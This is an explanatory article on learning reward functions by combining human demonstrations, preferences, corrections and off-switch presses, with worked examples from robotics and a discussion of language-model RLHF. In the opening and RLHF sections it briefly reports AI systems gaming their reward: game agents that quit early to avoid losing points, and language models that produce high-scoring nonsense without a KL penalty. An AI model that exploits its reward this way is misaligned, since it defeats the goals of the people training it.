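# Combining demonstrations and preferences to learn reward functions, in robots and in language models

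## What is a reward function, and why learn it from both demonstrations and preferences?

A reward function is a rule that gives each behaviour a number, higher for behaviour that a person wants more. It is the usual way to state a goal in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and adjusts them to collect more reward. The rule is easy to write for a board game, where a win can earn one point and a loss nothing. It is much harder to write for a household robot or a car in city traffic, and a rule that leaves something out can produce odd results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions game-playing agents that quit early to avoid losing points.

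The alternative is to learn the reward function from people, commonly from demonstrations or preferences. In a demonstration, a person or other expert shows the wanted behaviour. A preference is a judgement that one attempt is better than another. Since 2018, researchers in robotics and simulated control have combined the two and usually reported better rewards from less human effort. Developers of language models also collect both kinds of data, but usually use them in separate stages of training. Whether the gains from robotics would carry over to language models is an open question.

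### Trajectories and rewards

A trajectory is one complete attempt at a task, meaning the sequence of states the system passes through and the actions it takes. Much robotics work scores trajectories with a simple weighted sum:

R(ξ) = ω · Φ(ξ)

Here ξ is the trajectory, Φ(ξ) is a short list of measured features, and ω is a list of weights, one per feature. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The designer supplies the features, so the robot only has to learn the weights.

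*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) uses this form for the seven-jointed arm of a Fetch robot. The arm must reach a goal while staying low over a table and keeping away from a box. The features are the gripper's average distance to the goal, its average height above the table and its average distance from the box. The table below applies the formula to three invented trajectories, with all distances in tens of centimetres. The "cautious" weights are (−0.6, −0.2, 0.7), for someone who cares mostly about avoiding the box. The "low" weights are (−0.6, −0.7, 0.2), for someone who cares mostly about staying low.

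| Trajectory | Distance to goal | Height | Distance to box | Reward, cautious weights | Reward, low weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: low, wide of the box | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.7 | −1.3 |
| B: low, close to the box | 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.7 | −1.7 |
| C: high, wide of the box | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.3 | −2.7 |

The linear form needs little data, which matters when every data point takes a person's time. But its features must cover everything the person cares about. If the person also cares how fast the arm moves, no choice of these three weights can represent that. A neural network can learn its own features from raw trajectories, but it needs far more feedback.

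### What demonstrations offer, and what they lack

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations by looking for rewards under which the demonstrated trajectories are close to the best available. Most methods allow for human error by assuming that a person produces a trajectory ξ with probability proportional to exp(β·R(ξ)), where R(ξ) is the trajectory's reward. When β, the rationality coefficient, is zero, the person acts at random, and at higher values their choices follow their true reward more reliably. The likelihood of a reward function is the probability of the observed feedback if that function were the true one, so functions with a higher likelihood explain the feedback better.

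A simpler option, called behavioural cloning, is to copy the expert's actions without learning a reward. Its classic weakness is that a small mistake can take the system into a situation that no demonstration covered, where further mistakes follow. A learned reward still gives the system a goal there. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) makes this case for inverse reinforcement learning, but also cites a newer analysis in which cloning holds up over long tasks, provided the imitation loss reaches its exact minimum.

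A demonstration is informative because the person has in effect selected one trajectory from everything the arm could have done, which conveys the route, the timing and the trade-offs. But it can leave the reward ambiguous. Suppose a person demonstrates trajectory A from the table, which has the highest reward of the three under both the cautious weights and the low weights. With β set to 1 and only these three options, the probability of demonstrating A is 0.52 in both cases, so the demonstration gives the robot no reason to favour either set of weights. This doesn't matter until someone puts a second object in the low, wide path. The arm must then choose between B and C, and the two sets of weights rank them differently.

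This is a small example of a general problem. Kaufmann and colleagues write that demonstrations do not in general allow a learner to identify the reward robustly, and that inverse reinforcement learning struggles to outperform the demonstrator and works only where good demonstrations are available.

Good demonstrations are hard to give on a robot arm with many joints. Bıyık and colleagues had 15 people steer the Fetch arm from a keyboard. Many struggled, and one commented, "I had a hard time controlling the robot". These mistakes add noise to the data, and a learner that treats the noise as intentional will learn the wrong reward weights.

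A different problem arises when people demonstrate competently but do not want the machine to behave as they do. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this in a driving simulator. Fifteen students first drove a 9.6-mile course. In a later session they rode as passengers while a simulated autonomous car repeated some of the same tasks in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that participants would not recognise their own driving.

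Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own on at least one task, and on average the preferred style was significantly more defensive. On each task, 80 to 93 percent preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, but 46 to 67 percent were wrong about which style that was.

The study was small, its simulator gave no sensation of motion, and the difference was statistically significant on only two of the four tasks. On one task, the average preference was more aggressive than the participants' own driving. The study is therefore better evidence that the gap exists than of its size, or even its direction in a given situation. The gap matters because more demonstrations cannot close it. Random errors average out over many demonstrations, but a driver who always follows other cars more closely than they would like as a passenger will show the same bias in every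 one.

### What preferences offer, and what they lack

Preference learning asks the person to judge attempts instead of producing them. The standard way to turn such judgements into a reward is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers trajectory ξ₁ to trajectory ξ₂:

P(ξ₁ preferred to ξ₂) = exp R(ξ₁) / (exp R(ξ₁) + exp R(ξ₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(ξ₂) − R(ξ₁)))

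Under the cautious weights, trajectories C and B from the table have rewards of 0.3 and −0.7, a difference of 1. The probability that a cautious person picks C over B is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. With equal rewards it would be 0.5, and with a difference of 3 it would be 0.95. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every reward would leave the probabilities unchanged. To learn a reward, the algorithm adjusts the weights (or the parameters of a neural network) to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

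The same comparison helps resolve the ambiguity that the demonstration left. Under the low weights, the difference between C and B is −1, so a person with those weights picks C with probability 0.27. If the robot initially considers both sets of weights equally likely and the person picks C, the odds become 73 to 27 in favour of the cautious weights. Five independent comparisons like this, all with the same result, would raise the odds to about 148 to 1.

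The main weakness of preferences is that each answer carries little information, so the robot needs several. A choice between two options carries at most one bit, the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely beforehand. In the example, the answer carries only about 0.16 bits because the person sometimes picks the worse trajectory. By comparison, an error-free choice of one trajectory from a thousand equally likely ones would carry about ten bits, although some or all of those bits may concern things the robot did not need to know, as trajectory A showed.

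A plain comparison also doesn't record how strongly the person prefers one option. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) gives an example with two kinds of action. The evaluator always values the first at 1. The second is worth 10, but the evaluator recognises this in only 40 percent of cases and otherwise values it at 0. The first wins 60 percent of the comparisons, so the learned reward will favour it, even though the evaluator values the second at 4 on average.

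Preferences nevertheless avoid some weaknesses of demonstrations. People can judge a movement that they could not perform themselves, so the quality of their answers does not depend on their skill with a keyboard. They also judge the machine's behaviour directly. For example, a passenger who rates a ride is reporting how they want to be driven. Finally, the learner can choose which two trajectories to show, as in the comparison of B and C, but it cannot choose which demonstrations it receives.

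Bıyık and colleagues therefore treat the two sources as complementary. Their method, DemPref, uses demonstrations to form a rough overall estimate of the reward, then uses comparisons to refine it. Other researchers go further and fit one reward to demonstrations and preferences at the same time, an approach called joint reward learning.

### The same ingredients in language models

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its equivalent of a trajectory is a prompt and the response. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that the main difference from robotics is that in the standard setup the response does not determine the next prompt, so each prompt and response form a complete episode, with a single reward for the whole response. A demonstration is a prompt with a good response written by an expert, and a preference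 is a judgement of which of two responses to the same prompt is better.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses by making each successive token of the example more probable. It is a form of behavioural cloning, so it doesn't produce a reward function.

A reward model is a neural network that takes a trajectory or response and outputs its reward. For language models, developers usually fit it to preferences with the Bradley-Terry formula.

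Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to preferences and then trains the language model to score well on it. It normally starts from a model that has already been through SFT. By late 2026, Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, replaces the reward model.

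The KL penalty keeps the trained model close to the model it started from. Training maximises the average reward minus λ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original model's. Papers usually write λ as β, which can be confused with the rationality coefficient. Casper and colleagues note that without such a penalty, language models often learn to produce nonsense that scores well.

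Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on preferences without a separate reward model. For the model that maximises reward minus a KL penalty, the difference in reward between two responses equals λ times the difference in how much training has raised each one's log-probability. DPO substitutes this expression for the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the language model to fit the preferences.

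### Would joint learning help language models?

In this standard setup, only the preferences shape the reward. The demonstrations shape the model's starting point, and the KL penalty preserves some of their influence, but nobody infers what reward the people who wrote them were following.

Casper and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it was unclear which type of feedback, or which combination of types, is best for learning human goals. Among possible remedies for the limits of RLHF, they listed robotics methods that learn one reward from demonstrations, preferences and other feedback, but they warned that these methods are sensitive to their assumptions about how people give feedback. Two of the co-authors, Erdem Bıyık and Dorsa Sadigh, had helped develop one such method, DemPref.

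Two years later Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, still saw "a broad lack of principled use of other feedback types" in the fine-tuning of language models. They worry that when a system learns from demonstrations first and preferences second, as is usual, the second stage may erase information that only the demonstrations contained, or the system may never use that information. They tested their own method with computer-generated feedback in simulated environments, so their results do not settle whether it would help with language models. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that demonstrations, ratings and written critiques can often provide richer supervision than preferences, particularly on personalised or open-ended tasks.

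In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues observed that demonstrations and preferences can both reveal a reward, and that training on either maximises a likelihood. They asked why the usual methods learn rewards only from preferences, and why those methods need separate stages.

There are reasons to expect some of the robotics results to transfer to language models. Demonstrations are the more expensive source in both fields. Zeng and colleagues report that example responses typically cost more to obtain than preferences, so learning more from each one would be useful. But the fields also differ considerably. The Fetch arm's reward has three weights to learn, whereas a reward model for language is a large neural network. Example responses also sometimes come from a stronger language model, and assumptions about human error may not fit it. The driving study is not a finding about text, although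 it is easy to imagine a person who writes long answers and prefers to read short ones. A fair test would use the same demonstrations and preferences both in the usual stages and to fit a single reward, with everything else held equal.

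## How can different kinds of feedback be read as evidence about one reward?

Fitting one reward to several kinds of feedback requires a common way to score them. A person might demonstrate a movement, answer a question about their preferences, grab a robot's arm, or hit its off switch. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each of these as a choice among things the person could have done, and assume that people tend to choose what leads to more reward.

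This model, reward-rational choice, needs two ingredients for each kind of feedback. The choice set contains the options that the learner assumes the person chose from. The grounding function turns each option into robot behaviour. Grounding is necessary because a reward function scores only trajectories, so it has no value for a push or a spoken instruction until something links them to a trajectory. The probability that the person picks option c is then:

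P(c | R) = exp(β · R(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · R(ψ(c′)))

Here R is a candidate reward function, ψ(c) is the trajectory that the grounding function assigns to option c, and β is the rationality coefficient. The sum in the denominator runs over every option c′ in the choice set, so the probabilities add up to 1. When an option fits many trajectories, as "avoid the rug" fits every path that stays off the rug, the formula uses the average reward of those trajectories.

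Psychologists and economists have long used this form, known as the Boltzmann model. Jeon and colleagues justify it by assuming that people settle for options that are good enough. If we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best option on average, the Boltzmann distribution adds no further assumptions, because it has the highest entropy of all probability distributions with that average shortfall. A smaller shortfall corresponds to a higher β. This makes the formula a reasonable default, but it is not evidence that real mistakes follow it.

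### Four kinds of feedback as choices

| Feedback | Choice set | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | Each trajectory stands for itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | Each trajectory stands for itself |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned trajectory, bent smoothly to fit the push |
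| Switching off | Switch off, or do nothing | Off: the motion so far, then standing still. Nothing: the planned trajectory |

For a comparison, the denominator has two terms and the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model with β added. For a demonstration, the choice set is implicit, meaning that nobody lists the alternatives and the learner relies on the person to have searched through them. According to Jeon and colleagues, implicit choice sets have the advantage that they can be far larger than anything a person could look through on a screen, but the learner may get them wrong.

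A correction is harder to interpret. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug too high above a table and someone pushes it down. The push changes the position of the joints at one moment. If only that point in the trajectory changed, the arm would jerk suddenly, which nobody wants. The grounding function instead finds a trajectory close to the original that passes through the new point and keeps the same start and end. It measures closeness in a way that ties neighbouring points together, so moving one point bends the whole path.

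In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) used this grounding on a real seven-jointed arm. Their learner compares the features of the bent trajectory with those of the original and shifts the reward weights in the direction of the difference. If the push brought the mug closer to the table, the weight on closeness goes up, so the arm stays lower for the rest of the task. But a push meant to lower the mug may also tilt it, and the learner will then change the weight on tilt as well. The researchers therefore assume that each push targets one feature, and their learner estimates which one and updates only that weight.

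In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced the idea that pressing an off switch is evidence about a person's goals. They studied a robot with a single action to take or not take. Jeon and colleagues extend the idea to a longer task, where switching the robot off at a given moment means that the person would rather it stand still than finish what it was doing.

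Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) model the same act differently in *MAVRL*. They assume that a person becomes more likely to intervene as the robot's actions fall further behind the best ones available. Under their model, a stop is evidence that the robot could have done better, even if carrying on would have been better than standing still. Somebody therefore has to decide what the alternatives were before using the formula to interpret a piece of feedback.

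Jeon and colleagues apply the same method to spoken instructions, praise and punishment, reward functions that an engineer writes by hand, and even the state of a room. If a carpet beside a paved path shows no footprints, people have probably been avoiding it, and a robot can infer that it should too.

### A worked example

Jeon and colleagues illustrate their model with a robot that has to reach a goal in a grid world with a rug in it. The example below is a simplified version with invented numbers. The robot considers three candidate rewards. Under "goal and rug", reaching the goal earns 2 and going on the rug costs 2. Under "goal only", the rug doesn't matter. Under "rug only", the goal doesn't matter. Just four trajectories are possible:

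| Trajectory | Goal and rug | Goal only | Rug only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the rug to the goal | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Across the rug to the goal | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Stops short of the goal, off the rug | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stops on the rug | −2 | 0 | −2 |

The robot's belief is its probability distribution over the candidate rewards. It starts at one third for each, and β is 1. The person first demonstrates the path around the rug to the goal. The choice set is all four trajectories, so the probability of this demonstration under "goal and rug" is:

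exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0) + exp(0) + exp(−2)) = 7.39 / 9.52 = 0.78

The same calculation gives 0.44 under each of the other two rewards. Under Bayes' rule, we multiply each starting belief by the matching probability, then divide each result by their total so that the new beliefs add up to 1.

Next, the robot shows the person the first two trajectories in the table and asks which is better. The person picks the path around the rug. Under both "goal and rug" and "rug only", that path has a reward 2 higher than the other, so the probability of this answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88. Under "goal only", the two paths have equal reward and the probability is 0.5.

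| | Goal and rug | Goal only | Rug only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Probability of the demonstration | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Belief after the demonstration | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Belief after the comparison | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

(Rounding means that some rows do not add up to exactly 1.)

The comparison makes "goal only" less likely but doesn't change the odds between the other two rewards, because both of the compared trajectories reach the goal. The demonstration did change those odds, because its choice set includes trajectories that miss the goal. How much feedback reveals therefore depends on what the person rejected as well as what they chose.

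*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares how many rewards each of the four kinds of feedback in the table above can rule out. It considers the limit of very high β, where the person never errs and each choice rules out every reward that ranks the chosen option below an alternative. With five pieces of feedback in one simulated environment, demonstrations ruled out the most rewards, because each one is chosen over many alternatives at once. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out the most, because they can rank any two trajectories, including bad ones that no expert would demonstrate. Stops ruled out the least in both cases. These rankings assume that people make no mistakes, which is optimistic for demonstrations on a robot arm.

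### Why the probabilities multiply

The update used the belief after the demonstration as the starting point for the comparison. This is the same as multiplying the two likelihoods and updating once:

P(all feedback | R) = P(demonstration | R) × P(comparison | R) × …

The order of the items doesn't matter, and each can have its own choice set, grounding and β. The learner doesn't have to convert pushes into preferences or preferences into demonstrations, because every item contributes a probability under the same candidate rewards. In principle, nobody has to set the relative weights by hand either, because an item changes the belief only to the extent that its probability differs between the candidates.

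The multiplication is valid only if the items are independent given the reward, meaning that once the true reward is known, one item's errors don't help predict another's. If a person answers one comparison and then repeats that answer out of habit, the repeats add no information, but the multiplication counts each of them as new evidence. Physical corrections can break the assumption too, because people often make several related pushes. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) therefore models related corrections as a sequence.

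The method also assumes that all the feedback reflects a single true reward. The driving study by Basu and colleagues gives a reason to doubt this. Someone who drives one way but wants to be driven another has, in effect, one reward for their demonstrations and another for their preferences, and multiplying the likelihoods would produce a compromise that may suit neither. The same problem can arise when the feedback comes from different people. Jeon and colleagues note that a system's designers and its users may want different things, and that how to combine their wishes ethically is an open question.

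Finally, the choice set and β have to be roughly right. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) examine what happens when they are not.

### The denominator problem

In the rug example, the denominator for the demonstration had four terms, but a realistic one has far too many to add up. If each of an arm's seven joints can move forward, move back or stay still at each step, the arm has 2,187 possible moves per step and more than 10³³ possible trajectories of ten steps. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. The sum also depends on the reward, so the learner has to recompute it every time the reward changes.

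*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that computing this sum amounts to solving a reinforcement learning problem in full, with a bonus for varied behaviour. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes it as the main computational challenge in this family of methods. Baur and colleagues call exact inference "doubly intractable", because Bayes' rule adds a second sum, over all possible reward functions. Comparisons avoid the first problem because their denominator has only two terms.

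One option is to break the demonstration into a series of smaller choices. Larian and colleagues, like Baur and colleagues, treat each action as a choice among the actions available at that moment, which may be few. But they score each action by the total reward it can lead to if the robot acts optimally from then on. Calculating that total still requires solving the task for each candidate reward, or training a second network to estimate it.

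Another approach is to estimate the sum from a sample. The learner draws trajectories, divides each one's exp(R) by the probability of drawing it, and takes the average. *Guided Cost Learning* (2016) trains the sampler by reinforcement learning on the current reward, so that it concentrates on the trajectories that contribute most to the sum. The estimate is unreliable when the sampler misses those trajectories, as *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) points out.

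The rug example shows how bad this can get. Under "goal and rug", the path around the rug contributes 7.39 to the total of 9.52. Suppose a sampler draws that path only 1 percent of the time and splits the remaining draws equally among the other three. In more than a third of all samples of 100 trajectories, the path will not appear at all, and the estimated total will be about 2.2. The demonstration's apparent probability would then be 7.39 / 2.2, or more than 3, which is impossible.

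For corrections, Losey and colleagues replace the sum with an approximation around the robot's current trajectory. The approximation has a simple formula, so it needs no sampling and is fast enough to update the robot while the person is still pushing it.

A more drastic solution is to compare the demonstration with a few alternatives instead of all of them. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, generate the alternatives by adding smooth random deformations to the demonstrated path, then train a neural network to give the original a higher reward than each deformed copy. In simulations with six pieces of feedback per task, their method, which learned the reward from scratch, did about as well as a reward-rational choice method that was given all the relevant features in advance.

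However, nearby alternatives provide only local information. In the rug example, if every deformed copy also reached the goal, the demonstration would no longer be evidence that the goal matters. Brown and colleagues criticise Mehta and Losey's method for losing the information that a demonstration is better than most other trajectories, not only its neighbours.

Their own method, LEOPARD, compares demonstrations with trajectories that the learning agent has already produced, which require no extra data collection and can be very different from the demonstration. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) use random behaviour as the alternative, and report that it worked better in their experiments than other imperfect attempts. Both approaches assume that the demonstration is better than the alternatives. This is safe for random behaviour, but less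 so as an agent approaches the demonstrator's level. Both also calculate how probable the demonstration was among the chosen alternatives, rather than among everything the person could have done. The result therefore only approximates the Bayesian update, and its probabilities deserve less trust.

### The choice of feedback as evidence

When several kinds of feedback are available, the person also chooses which kind to give. For example, someone who switches a robot off has chosen not to correct it. Jeon and colleagues call this choice the meta-choice and argue that it gives additional information about the reward.

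Suppose, after the demonstration and the comparison, the robot heads for the goal by the direct route and the person switches it off at the edge of the rug. Standing still there has a reward of 0 under all three candidates. Carrying on has a reward of 0 under "goal and rug", 2 under "goal only" and −2 under "rug only". The probabilities of switching off are therefore 0.50, 0.12 and 0.88 respectively. The robot's belief moves to 0.48 for "goal and rug", 0.04 for "goal only" and 0.48 for "rug only".

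Now suppose the person could also have pushed the robot onto the path around the rug. A person who cares about the goal would probably have done so. Jeon and colleagues model this as two choices, each with its own rationality coefficient. The person first picks a kind of feedback, favouring kinds that lead to a higher reward on average, and then picks an option within it. If both coefficients are 1 and the only correction available is the push around the rug, the probability of picking the off switch over a correction is 0.15 under "goal and rug", 0.44 under "goal only" and 0.50 under "rug only". Multiplying in these probabilities changes the final belief to 0.22 for "goal and rug", 0.05 for "goal only" and 0.73 for "rug only", so the same press of the off switch now points clearly to "rug only".

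Jeon and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people in a grid world with lava. In one layout, every available correction would have taken the robot through the lava, so switching it off was the best choice. A learner that took the person's choice of feedback type into account became more confident that lava was bad than a learner that ignored that choice. In another layout, a correction was the best choice, and the person's decision not to use the off switch was evidence that reaching the goal mattered. In both layouts, the rewards learned by considering the choice of feedback type led to better behaviour in new environments, and the advantage grew as the simulated people made that choice more rationally.

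Those simulated people followed the model exactly, but real people may not. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a person may avoid a kind of feedback because it takes more effort. For example, someone may press the off switch simply because it is closer than the robot's arm. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which people usually preferred ranking the robot's attempts when there were many possible actions, and preferred making small improvements when the task was complex. This suggests that people's choice of feedback depends on convenience as well as on the reward.

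In a further simulation by Jeon and colleagues, the learned reward was much worse when people picked the kind of feedback at random but the learner assumed they had chosen it deliberately. When people did choose with some care, it mattered little whether the learner had the right value for how careful they were. Jeon and colleagues therefore recommend dropping the assumption of deliberate choice for anyone who seems to choose poorly between kinds of feedback.

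## What does a robot gain by starting with demonstrations and then asking for preferences?

DemPref collects demonstrations first and then asks for preferences. Because this order is fixed in advance, the designer doesn't have to guess why a person chose one kind of feedback over the other. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method. Bıyık and colleagues later improved how it chooses questions and proved a theorem about the order.

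A learner that starts with comparisons alone usually takes a long time to find the rough region where the true reward weights lie, but it narrows them down quickly once it gets there. Even a clumsy demonstration can point to that region straight away.

### How the belief changes

DemPref uses the linear reward R(ξ) = ω · Φ(ξ), with hand-made features Φ and unknown weights ω. It limits the length of ω to 1 and initially treats all the weights within that limit as equally likely. The method then works as follows:

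1. The person gives one or more demonstrations.
2. The robot adds up the features of the demonstrations and forms its initial belief: b₀(ω) ∝ exp(β_D · ω · ΣΦ(ξ_D)). Here β_D is the rationality coefficient for demonstrations.
3. The robot shows the person two trajectories and asks which is better.
4. The robot multiplies its belief in each ω by the probability that a person with those weights would give that answer, using the Bradley-Terry formula. It then returns to step 3, until another question no longer seems worth the person's time.

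After a few answers, no simple formula describes the belief, so the program represents it with a large sample of weight vectors, in which those that explain the feedback well appear more often.

Palan and colleagues set the rationality coefficient to 0.1 for demonstrations and 5 for answers to preference questions. The learner therefore treats answers as far more reliable, and a few of them can outweigh a bad demonstration.

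### The missing denominator

The initial belief in step 2 leaves out the denominator of the demonstration's likelihood, which is the sum over every trajectory the person could have shown. Bıyık and colleagues write that the probability is proportional to the numerator, exp(β_D · ω · Φ(ξ_D)), and Palan and colleagues use the same shortened formula. Dropping the denominator is correct when comparing trajectories under one set of weights, because they all share it, but a belief compares different sets of weights, each with its own denominator.

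The shortcut avoids that computationally demanding sum, but it changes which weights become more probable. The full formula makes weights more probable when the demonstration scores well compared with its alternatives, whereas the shortened one does so whenever the demonstration scores well, even if every other trajectory scores just as well.

In the first section's example of three arm trajectories, with β_D set to 1, trajectory A had a probability of 0.52 under both the cautious weights and the low weights, so demonstrating it should leave the robot undecided. The shortened formula instead gives odds of exp(0.7) to exp(−1.3), or 7.4 to 1, in favour of the cautious weights, only because those weights give the three trajectories higher rewards, each by 2 points on average. A person who actually has the low weights would have to choose B over C twice to bring the odds back to even.

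The problem is partly due to where each feature's zero lies. A distance is never negative, so any demonstration raises the belief in positive weights on every distance, including weights that reward the arm for staying away from its goal. One remedy is to subtract the average trajectory's features from the demonstration's. In this example, that brings the odds back to even. In general, it only approximates the full formula, and the approximation is good only when β_D is small.

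A small β_D also limits the damage directly. At β_D = 0.1, the misleading odds in the example fall from 7.4:1 to about 1.2:1, but the demonstration's real evidence gets weaker too. How much the shortcut matters on a robot depends on how the designer scaled and centred the features, and neither paper compares the shortcut with the full formula.

*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) extends the initial belief to any reward function with adjustable parameters, again omitting the denominator. Leaving it out is riskier here because a flexible function can raise the reward of every trajectory at once, whereas the limit on the length of ω restricts how far a linear function can do so.

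### How many questions does a demonstration save?

Palan and colleagues measured the benefit in three simulated tasks: driving on a highway, landing a spacecraft and reaching with the Fetch arm. They chose a "true" set of reward weights for each task. A program produced the demonstrations by searching for trajectories with a high true reward, and a simulated person answered the preference questions. The score was the average cosine similarity between the weights in the robot's belief and the true weights, which is 1 when they all point in the same direction. The researchers ran each condition eight times.

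The table shows how many questions the learner needed to reach the score that it reached with one demonstration and 10 questions.

| Task | Weights to learn | Questions after one demonstration | Questions with no demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 4 | 10 | 30 |
| Lunar Lander | 4 | 10 | 35 |
| Fetch arm | 3 | 10 | 20 |

One demonstration therefore replaced between 10 and 25 questions. These numbers seem rough, since the paper describes runs of 25 questions and does not explain how it arrived at 30 and 35. The learner also chose its questions by an older rule that Bıyık and colleagues later improved on. With better questions, a demonstration might replace fewer of them.

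More demonstrations did not always help. Three worked better than one on Lunar Lander, but on Driver they did so only for about the first 10 questions. On the Fetch arm, three worked worse than one, though still better than none. Palan and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are much harder to produce for the arm. Several poor ones concentrate the robot's belief around the wrong reward weights, and the answers to the preference questions then have to correct it.

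The missing denominator may have contributed. In the shortened formula, each demonstration adds its features to the exponent, so any distortion grows with the number of demonstrations. With β_D at 1, three demonstrations of trajectory A would give odds of about 400 to 1 in favor of the cautious weights, while the full formula would still give even odds. The experiments cannot separate this effect from that of the poor demonstrations.

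Palan and colleagues tried a second use for the demonstration, which they call iterated correction. The robot includes the demonstration as a third option in its question, and the person ranks all three. The top-ranked option replaces the demonstration in the next question. This ensures that at least one option is reasonable, even when the search for good questions on a complex robot produces two useless trajectories.

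One experiment tested this using the best and the worst of 100 generated demonstrations. When the learner started from the worst, 10 questions with iterated correction worked as well as about 20 without it on Lunar Lander and well over 25 on Driver. When it started from the best, 10 questions with correction matched about 15 without it on Lunar Lander and about 20 on Driver, but the improvement on Lunar Lander was not statistically significant. Some of the gain may come from asking for rankings, because ranking three options gives more information than choosing between two. In a separate test, ranking three options taught the learner as much as picking the best of five.

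### Should the demonstrations come first?

Bıyık and colleagues prove that a robot that receives demonstrations and then chooses its questions gains at least as much information about ω as a robot that asks its questions first.

The proof splits the total information into two parts:

total information = information from the demonstrations + extra information from the answers, given the demonstrations

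This split is valid whether the demonstrations or the preferences come first. The first part is the same in either order, because the robot doesn't influence what the person demonstrates. Only the second part can differ, because a robot that has already seen the demonstrations can tailor its questions to what is still unclear. The person's answers should then add at least as much as they would if the robot had asked first.

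For a single question, this follows directly from how the robot chooses. It picks the question with the highest expected information gain given the demonstrations, so that gain is at least as high as for the question it would have picked without seeing them.

The argument has a gap when the robot asks several questions. DemPref is greedy, meaning that it picks the best next question without considering the ones after it. That choice can make later questions less informative, so a greedy sequence chosen with the demonstrations may gain less information in total than one chosen without them. Bıyık and colleagues note, just after the proof, that greedy information gain comes with no theoretical guarantee.

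An invented example shows that the gap is real. A robot can ask a person two questions to find out whether they want its arm low or high, and slow or fast. The four combinations are equally likely, and the person answers without error. Each question can be about height alone, speed alone, or whether the person would accept a route closer to the box to get one particular combination, such as low and slow. Only someone who wants exactly that combination would agree.

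Without a demonstration, the height and speed questions are worth 1 bit each, and a question about a combination is worth 0.81 bits. The greedy robot asks about height and then speed, and always finds the right combination.

Now suppose the person first demonstrates a low, slow movement. The robot's belief in "low and slow" rises to 0.49, with 0.21 each for "low and fast" and "high and slow", and 0.09 for "high and fast".

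| Question | Value with no demonstration | Value after the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Height alone | 1.00 bit | 0.88 bits |
| Speed alone | 1.00 bit | 0.88 bits |
| "Low and slow" or not | 0.81 bits | 1.00 bit |

The greedy robot now asks about "low and slow". If the answer is no, three combinations remain, and one more question cannot always separate them. In 30 percent of cases the robot ends with two combinations left. Starting with the demonstration made the result worse, so the theorem does not hold for every greedy sequence.

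The guarantee would hold if the robot planned all its questions together, because it could always use the plan it would have made without the demonstration. But finding the best plan is too hard to compute in general, which is why DemPref chooses questions greedily. The proof also requires the belief to be correct, so with the denominator missing, there is no guarantee even for a single question.

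In practice, starting with demonstrations seems to work better. Bıyık and colleagues tested this in four simulated environments, with 100 randomly drawn reward functions in each. One learner received a demonstration and then asked 15 questions, another asked its questions first and then used the demonstration, and a third had no demonstration. Starting with the demonstration gave consistently higher scores than using it last, but the differences were small, especially on the Fetch arm. After only a few questions, both learners with a demonstration scored far above the one without.

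The researchers used only one demonstration to make the effect of order visible, since with more the difference almost disappeared. That demonstration was also the best available trajectory for the simulated person's reward, without the errors a real person would make. So having a demonstration matters much more than whether it comes before or after the preference questions.

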